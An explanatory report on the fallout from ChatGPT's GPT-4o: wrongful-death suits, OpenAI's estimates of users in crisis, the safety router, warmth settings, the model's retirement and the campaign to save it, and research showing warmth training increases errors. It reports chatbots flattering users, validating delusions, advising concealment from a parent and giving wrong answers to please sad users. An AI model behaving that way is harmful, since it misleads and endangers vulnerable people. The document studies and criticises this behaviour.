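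His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges two defects, ChatGPT's design and its lack of adequate warnings. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied in November that Raine's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years. Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote, since one long chat history can contain both a hundred referrals to a hotline and advice to hide things from a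 parent. They disagree mainly about whether ChatGPT caused his death. After the Raines sued, but before its November reply, OpenAI had conceded that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

On 6 November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The documented warning from OpenAI's Model Behavior team was about HH, which came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch, so that warning does not support a claim about the launch.

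Early in 2026 a judge grouped 12 suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, over the Raines' objection. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits all allege GPT-4o is a defective product. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

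Plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court in July that there were about two dozen suits and might soon be 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the coordinated group had reached 33 suits by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. The families argue that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a design defect.

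Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models, and the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was manipulating users to build dependency. What is known about HH supports part of this claim, because OpenAI compared candidate models by how often people came back, but it doesn't show that anybody there set out to make users dependent.

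One of the October suits differs from the usual account of GPT-4o because it concerns a death after OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family says he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, about six weeks after the removal. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If these allegations are true, ChatGPT can have dangerous conversations without GPT-4o or flattery, and retiring the model removed only part of the risk.

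### How many people were in trouble

For most of 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Reporters found some cases before the company did. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

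The count shows that such crises happened. It is probably far too low, because reporters learn only of cases where the person or their family comes forward. It can't give a rate or show how many of the 50 people would have become ill anyway. But HH was public for only four days, and the Times describes people returning to the chatbot for many hours a day through the spring and summer, so the trouble continued with GG, which OpenAI had restored as the more balanced version.

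OpenAI published its own estimates on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
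| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what each kind of conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. After GPT-5's release in August, the company's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated how many users active in a given week showed each sign. Attachment counted as a concern when it seemed to come at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

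OpenAI warned that the numbers might change substantially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method matter. Its detection system cannot catch a useful share of real cases without some false alarms. Suppose it flags 70 users in every 100,000. It might have caught 40 of 50 people in trouble and wrongly flagged 30 others, or it might have caught 60 of 120 and wrongly flagged 10. The rate is 0.07% in both cases, though the second population has more than twice as many people in trouble. If OpenAI corrected for such errors, it did not say how.

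The estimates also don't show whether these signs had been more common under GPT-4o, because OpenAI took the sample when GPT-5 was the default and had no comparable figure from the spring. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the signs, since some people would have been manic or suicidal without it. Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. That share is much larger than 0.07%, but it includes people who could be harmed as well as those who show signs of harm in a given week.

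OpenAI had evidence that its replies were improving. On 3 October it had updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found that it gave 39% fewer undesired replies on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are imprecise. Gains over the previous version of GPT-5 looked larger, with compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rising from 50% to 97% on an automated test of emotional reliance. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, so any successor would tend to look better on them.

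Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory tested both models with the non-profit Common Sense Media, praised GPT-5's specific advice but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses matter for emotional reliance, which develops over many conversations.

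### The router

On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. For example, it would do this when the system detected "signs of acute distress". OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

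The announcement drew less anger than the switch itself, which users noticed in late September. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models partway through a conversation that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That wording is much broader than acute distress and would cover someone describing a sad film. Turley said that the system worked one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

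In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user writing as Lex reported that ChatGPT was silently passing prompts to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder's summary, harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Other users reported similar results. This is good evidence that the router caught harmless messages, but it doesn't show how often, because people testing a router don't send a typical mix of messages.

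We should expect a router to divert many harmless messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose, for illustration, that a router catches 90% of these and wrongly diverts 1% of all others. In 100,000 messages, it would correctly divert 45 and wrongly divert about 1,000, so about 96% of the rerouted messages would come from people who were not suicidal. Across the 2.5 billion messages ChatGPT was handling each day, it would wrongly divert about 25 million. Even a very accurate detector has this problem when what it looks for is rare.

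A false alarm would matter little if the safer model answered in nearly the same manner as GPT-4o. But for someone who had chosen GPT-4o for company, the familiar manner could vanish when they said something personal and return when they changed the subject. A person in real distress might take that as a rebuff. OpenAI's published tests compare the quality of replies to difficult messages, but they don't measure how an abrupt change of manner affects the user.

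Users complained that the switching was patronising, that OpenAI gave no notice when it happened, and that the company was blurring protections for children with restrictions on adults. In Wu's data, routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to GPT-4o's behaviour were the main theme of 4,540 posts, or 7.9% of those clear enough to classify. The complaint about notice is the strongest of the three. A short label on each rerouted reply would have taken OpenAI little effort and told people whether GPT-4o was still answering. In effect, people who selected GPT-4o now got it only until the conversation became emotional, and many of its defenders had chosen it for emotional conversations.

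### From one manner to many

While the router restricted users' choice of model, OpenAI was preparing to give them more choice over how ChatGPT behaved. On 16 September Altman wrote that the company should "treat our adult users like adults". In mid-October he announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. He said ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend for people who wanted that, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it, which OpenAI had until then prohibited.

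"Mitigate" is a fair word for what OpenAI's tests found, as long as it isn't taken to mean "solve". In the difficult conversations that clinicians judged, the October model still gave undesired replies at roughly half to three-fifths of GPT-4o's rate. OpenAI had published nothing on whether fewer users were having crises.

The company also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT friendlier. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.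 That is surely true for most people, but return rates had also been higher for HH.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November. Users could choose among styles that included "friendly", "candid" and "quirky", and OpenAI changed the default to one it described as warmer, more conversational and more emotionally aware. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) argued that the changes would improve ChatGPT for people who used it responsibly but could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people.

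OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT. By then it had added separate controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm, alongside base styles like Friendly. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's defenders had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. It was also working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy" replies. The feedback came from what OpenAI called a subset of Plus and Pro subscribers, but it influenced ChatGPT's default style for hundreds of millions of others.

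### What a warmth setting can fix

Warmth settings address the complaint Altman described in August, that some users want warmth and others want cold logic. They would nearly solve the problem if the disagreement were only about taste, because one user's choice to turn off emojis doesn't affect anyone else. They also help users who notice an unhealthy habit forming and want a plainer chatbot.

They do less for at-risk users who like what is harming them. In the earlier invented test of a warmer ChatGPT, 30% of users enjoyed the new manner, 65% found it a little tiresome and 5% were becoming dependent. Here is what would happen to those users under four arrangements.

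| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Average change in return rate | Vulnerable users who get the warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Cool manner for everyone | 0 | None |
| Warm manner for everyone | +1.65 points | All |
| Everyone chooses, and picks what they return to most | +2.30 points | All |
| Cool default, with a warmth setting that some people find | +1.12 points | 80% |

The company does better when users can choose a version than when everyone gets the same one. The 65% go back to the cool version, so a majority no longer loses out, and the complaints stop. Nothing changes for the vulnerable users, who choose the warm version because it is the one they return to. Every ordinary measure improves, so the company may have less reason to look for harm.

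The last row assumes that 40% of the people who merely enjoy warmth find the setting, compared with 80% of vulnerable people, who want it more. A cool default protects the 20% of vulnerable people who don't find it. That protection may be modest, but a warm default removes it, because it also applies to people who never open the menu. For people at risk, the warmer default in GPT-5.1 may therefore have mattered more than the new styles.

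All of this assumes that the warm manner causes the harm, which may be wrong. If a warmth control changed only tone, the houseplant seller would get a kind reply that still mentioned the $3 loss on each box, and would keep the job. Users could still become dependent, because it is also easy to prefer a kind and honest companion to other people. OpenAI's control can work this way only if a model can become warmer without also becoming more agreeable.

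Real outcomes would be better evidence than invented ones, but OpenAI's October figures compare one model with another and predate the GPT-5.1 styles. Comparing people who choose Friendly with those who don't would be misleading, because lonely people may be more likely to choose it. OpenAI would need to offer the control to a random half of a large group, then compare signs of emotional reliance across both halves, including people who were offered the control but never used it.

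Such a trial would have to be very large. The earlier assumptions were a normal emotional reliance rate of 0.15% and a rise of a fifth. If that rise affects only the one user in ten who changes the setting, the rate across the whole half rises by only 2%, and the trial would need about 26 million people in each half to detect it 80% of the time. Few companies could run a trial that size, but OpenAI had 800 million weekly users.

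### Teenagers, adults and the right to choose

OpenAI's case for letting adults choose depends on knowing who is an adult. In September 2025 it promised parental controls that would let parents link to a teenager's account, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. By late January 2026 it had introduced age prediction in most markets, which estimates whether a user is under 18, so that it could apply tighter rules to teenagers while it developed a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom.

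Age prediction can go wrong in both directions. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult rules, and an adult mistaken for a teenager loses choices that OpenAI says adults should have. Children's advocates also objected to the teenage version, ChatGPT for Teens. In October 2026 Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas during testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

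Even perfect age prediction would miss most of the adults at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in the five wrongful-death suits among the first eight cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. These five are not a representative sample, because lawyers chose which cases to bring, but three of them concerned adults, who would have had every choice OpenAI was proposing to offer.

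OpenAI's staff had argued about this before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots, and some said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the technology and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicide with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use it, but some colleagues replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

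The colleagues' argument deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI estimates that more than 99.8% of weekly users show no sign of heightened attachment, and a rule strict enough to protect the rest would take something from many people who are fine. It is insulting to them to have a conversation rerouted because the system mistook sadness for danger. Adults also choose companions, drinks and hobbies that harm a minority of people, and they seldom have to prove to the seller that they are stable.

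Drinkers know roughly what alcohol does, but people who choose Friendly have no published evidence on what months of it do to people like them. Alcohol also doesn't adapt to keep a particular person drinking. Someone in a manic episode may choose Friendly because it agrees with them. Respecting adults' choices therefore seems to require OpenAI to run the trial described above and publish the result. It would also be a reason to keep some protections that no setting can switch off, and to tell people whenever those protections change which model is answering.

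## February 2026 onward: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT and the campaign continues

On 29 January 2026, in a post that also promised adults more choice, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. On the same day it would also remove GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, which had displaced GPT-4o six months earlier.

### Reasons and notice

OpenAI argued that it had already replaced what people valued in GPT-4o. It said that its newer models had better personalities and gave more help with creative work, that users could adjust the tone, and that GPT-5.2 now accounted for nearly all use, while GPT-4o was the daily choice of just 0.1% of users. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

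The post did not mention delusions, emotional reliance or the lawsuits, although OpenAI had spent the autumn training newer models to handle conversations involving delusions and emotional reliance better than GPT-4o did. At least one employee had safety in mind. In November 2025 Roon wrote, in a since-deleted post that Wu reproduces, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." If safety influenced the decision, the lawsuits gave OpenAI an obvious reason not to say so, since plaintiffs were arguing that GPT-4o was a defective product. But because OpenAI did not cite safety, the model's defenders argued about usage figures, although the harm GPT-4o had done may have been a better reason to retire it.

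In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. The table shows how much notice OpenAI gave at each stage, using the dates in its *Deprecations* and its later list of API shutdowns.

| What OpenAI removed | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
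| chatgpt-4o-latest, the ChatGPT version offered to developers | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| First API version, dated May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| Last two API versions, dated August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | Due 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI gave GPT-4o users fifteen days' notice, which was better than none but half of what it had given users of the older voice mode. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that people who preferred the original GPT-5 had known since November that it would be retired in three months. Two weeks is enough time to save some conversations and try a replacement, but it is short for moving a working routine. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in August partly because users needed more time to move theirs.

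Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else had to choose a successor. One option was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had presented as shaped by feedback from GPT-4o's defenders, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. OpenAI also recommended that developers using chatgpt-4o-latest move to the chat version of GPT-5.1, which it shut down in July.

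### The protest in February

In Wu's data, posts under #keep4o rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around 13 February at a higher level than in August. They stayed high for some time, then declined but did not stop.

Free users had lost GPT-4o six months earlier, so far fewer people had it to lose in February, and the larger wave doesn't mean that more people missed it. The protesters were better organised, with an established hashtag and two weeks to prepare, and OpenAI did not back down. In August, after about a day, it had promised to restore the model, which took away much of the reason to keep posting.

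Protesters also posted in the live chat when Altman appeared on the podcast TBPN on 6 February. A host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman did not address the retirement directly but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". A petition to keep GPT-4o, started in April 2025 before either removal, passed 20,000 signatures.

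### How many people still chose GPT-4o

On 2 February other campaigners launched a petition that disputed the 0.1% figure. They made the fair points that free users could not select GPT-4o at all, and that ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted the older model had to switch back by hand.

Many reports put the number of GPT-4o users at 800,000. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift*, for example, took 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI's figure was for users choosing GPT-4o "each day", so it most naturally means a share of daily users. Somebody who opens ChatGPT only on Sundays counts towards the weekly total but only one of the seven daily totals. On that reading, the 800,000 figure would be right only if every weekly user used ChatGPT every day.

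OpenAI has not published how many people use ChatGPT each day. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says only that the number was at a record high. Each weekly user is active on at least one day in seven, so 800 million weekly users means an average of at least 114 million a day, and 0.1% of that is about 114,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of about 100,000 comes from the right kind of calculation, but it is based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, which is slightly too low to fit the weekly count.

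More people used GPT-4o over a week than on any one day. Suppose 250,000 people chose it on an average day, each using it three days a week. Then about 583,000 different people used it each week. The true weekly figure might not be far from 800,000, but multiplying a daily share by a weekly count doesn't show that.

The next step is to estimate the share among people who could choose the model. If nearly everyone who chose GPT-4o was paying, then:

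share of paying users choosing GPT-4o = 0.1% ÷ (paying users as a share of all daily users)

On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. Paying users were therefore about 6.6% of weekly users. Their share of daily users depends on how much more often they used ChatGPT than free users did, which OpenAI has not said. The table gives estimates of that share under three assumptions.

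| Assumption | Paying users as a share of daily users | Estimated share of them choosing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users came as often as free users | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Paying users were twice as likely to come on a given day | 12% | 0.8% |
| Paying users came daily and free users once a week | 33% | 0.3% |

The last row is an extreme case, and a figure near the middle row seems most likely. The estimates could be somewhat low, because OpenAI published the subscriber numbers a month after the 0.1% figure, following what it called a record start to the year for new subscriptions. Some subscribers may also have been on plans that did not include GPT-4o.

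The petitioners were right that 0.1% understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who had the option, probably by a factor of about eight. But even the highest estimate is one paying user in 65, so OpenAI's claim that only a small minority still chose the model remains true.

The petitioners also objected that ChatGPT kept switching people back, an effect that can't be quantified. A model that users must reselect will look less popular than the default. The 0.1% figure includes people who wanted GPT-4o enough to keep selecting it, but not those who mildly preferred it and gave up. It also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who kept choosing it, which is what the protest was about.

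### What remained, and the request for the weights

On 29 January OpenAI said there were "no changes at this time" to the API. That was accurate, since it had already announced in November that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known. But anyone who took the statement to mean that they could keep talking to the same GPT-4o through the API could do so for only four days after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Developers lost access to chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February. The remaining API versions predated the updates that gave GPT-4o much of the manner people missed.

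Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who rebuilt the model anyway, setting up their own chatbots through the API and using GPT-4o to train them. Those who built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a copy with extra training, will lose it too, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned copies along with the base model. The last two text versions are due to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave three, with no reason given in the list. GPT-4.1 also got three months, so OpenAI does not seem to have singled out GPT-4o.

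As the remaining versions disappeared, the campaign began to ask for less. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), follows the campaign up to 11 October. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, several hundred paper cranes and messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, or, if it would not do that yet, to promise publicly not to delete the model. On 7 October a campaigner, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all retired models. The proposal covered only the finished models, without the training data or methods, which BlueBeba compared to asking for a dish without the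 recipe.

Publishing the weights would let people run GPT-4o without OpenAI, which would no longer have to pay to serve it. The coalition argues that this is safe because OpenAI's own assessment in August 2024 rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. But that assessment came seven months before the March 2025 version the coalition wants, and none of its three categories covers what the families' lawsuits allege. The March 2025 version, GG, was the default during some of the delusional conversations that reporters uncovered. OpenAI could withdraw HH in a day, but once GG's weights were published, it could not withdraw them or send a suicidal user's message to a more careful model.

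A promise to keep the weights would avoid that risk and cost little. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI had not answered the campaign by October.

The request for open weights has always had less support than the request for access. The petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, and the February petition for open weights had 472. In Wu's data, which end before the coalition's statement, users asked for preservation or independent use in 976 posts, 3.5% of those that contained any demand. These posts cited rights or the public interest more often than a relationship with the model. People who just want their companion back may not see the model's weights as a way to get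 it.

### Research on grief for a changed companion

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied what happens when a company alters a chatbot people are attached to. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) summarises their main analysis, which covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The second update was the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers classified each post's mood and main emotion, and whether it mentioned loss or mental health.

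| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Negative posts rose more for Replika, which makes sense because the company sells intimacy, but the two updates also differed. Replika removed a feature outright. GPT-5's launch angered users for several reasons besides its tone, so some of the 13-point rise in negative ChatGPT posts has nothing to do with grief.

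The share of negative posts can also rise without anybody's mood changing. If an update doubled the number of posts and 46% of the extra ones were negative, the overall share would go from 20% to 33% even if no regular poster became unhappier. Posting on the main ChatGPT forum did surge that week. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are self-selected and that the words people use are not a clinical assessment, so the mental health figures can't show how many people became ill.

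*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a separate working paper, describes the team's surveys asking Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and also a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant, car or pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by losing the other things, but to mourn it more than any other technology and less only than a pet. This distinction is useful to a company deciding how to retire a model, because a refund or a better replacement may make up for disappointment but do little for mourning. The answers are predictions, though, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

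In another survey, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while ChatGPT users rated theirs with the chatbot below every human relationship. The average ChatGPT user evidently does not think of it as a companion, and the people who mourned GPT-4o were far from that average.

De Freitas argues that companies can hurt users who are attached to a chatbot, for example by updating it abruptly or having it plead when someone tries to leave, but does not consider the attachment itself harmful. De Freitas recommends that designers avoid these practices and keep other features, including availability, empathy and validation. Recommending validation without conditions is odd, given that GPT-4o was validating delusions in the spring of 2025. An abrupt update can also be the right decision, as it was when OpenAI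 withdrew HH.

A chatbot can also change, or seem to, without any announcement. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models included complaints that a partner's personality had drifted within the same model version. One user wrote that after time apart, the partner "feels kinda...different". Such complaints may be accurate, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under one name, but replies also vary by chance, and users can't tell whether an update or chance caused the difference.

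*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper from the MIT Media Lab, points out that theories of bereavement assume progress towards closure, but a companion that has "died" in an update may technically still be accessible. The researchers read posts from five communities. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, they found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users understood it. Some users believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or altered it. Those who thought the loss was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it.

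GPT-4o's users had unusually good grounds for thinking so. OpenAI had reversed the first removal within days, and after the second it left other versions running in the API, with shutdowns scheduled one at a time over the next eleven months. Each shutdown date gave the campaign something to prevent. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most healthy people would probably be fine, and that some users would grieve as they would for a friend. A single, final removal might have been easier for those users to mourn, but it would have been much harder on anyone who depended on GPT-4o for work.

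### GPT-4.5 and the Chinese companions

OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the opposite order from GPT-4o, removing it from the API in July 2025, three months after telling developers, and from ChatGPT in June 2026. Some people had tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, but by then nobody could do that with GPT-4.5.

On 15 July 2026, at least two of China's main chatbot platforms shut down the feature that let users create their own characters, including romantic partners. New national rules on human-like AI services took effect the same day. They forbid services to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships, and they ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, Jiang (姜, 2026) interviewed more than ten people who lost companions.

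One of them, a restaurant owner whom Jiang calls Cheng Yu, had started by asking a chatbot how to save a failing business and ended up with a partner called Ai Rui. Cheng Yu's last message did not go through because the platform had already deleted Ai Rui. Another user, a graduate student, had talked to the same character for 673 days and learned of the shutdown on 3 July, twelve days ahead. Users could export conversations to a separate app only by selecting them by hand, and the student could not export any because someone else had created the character. A third user paid to extract 35,000 messages and rebuilt the companion elsewhere within days. The new version had lost its sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but the user was happy to have it back.

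These users had lost a character, though the model beneath it may well have kept running. They still reacted much as GPT-4o's users did, with a boycott and nearly a thousand complaints to consumer bodies. Many publicly denied being emotionally dependent and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". Jiang attributes this partly to shame, since friends and relatives had treated some of them as deluded. The new rules gave them another reason to deny dependence, because admitting it would have supported the case for the shutdown.

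The platforms did not respond publicly to the protests, but given the timing, the rules probably led them to remove the feature. The rules, as Jiang quotes them, do not ban companions for adults. To keep offering them, a platform would have had to check users' ages reliably and judge in each conversation when affection became excessive catering. Removing the feature was simpler, but adults such as Cheng Yu lost it along with children.

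## Whether making a model warmer makes it more sycophantic

To find out whether warmth brings sycophancy with it, Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, trained five models to sound warmer and compared each one's answers with those of the original. One was GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version. The other four, Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, are models that anyone can download and modify. (The numbers give their size in billions of weights.)

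The researchers expected a trade-off because people who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting a friend. Models learn from human writing, where friendly language and this sort of tact tend to occur together, so a model that learns one may pick up the other.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They removed explicit content and sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and creative writing, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning, content or accuracy, and fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

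The researchers measured a reply's warmth by using GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more likely the reply is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models as they were after two passes.

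The tests had 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite a common misconception, 500 medical questions and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

Some versions of each question also added a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. Every version appeared both with and without a false belief stated by the user. That made 18 versions of each question and about 440,000 answers in all.

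### What warmth did to the answers

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, and the warm versions did worse on all four tasks. The results first appeared in a July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), with figures nearly identical to those in *Nature*.

| Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points | Preprint | *Nature* |
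|---|---|---|
| All plain questions, on average | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| Medical questions | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 | 12.1 |

The preprint said that sadness nearly doubled the gap between warm and original models, because it compared the gap of 11.9 with a baseline of 6.8 from another part of the analysis. The *Nature* version uses a more consistent baseline of 7.43 and reports a 60% increase.

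When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say that this is a hoax. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and say it is fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief.

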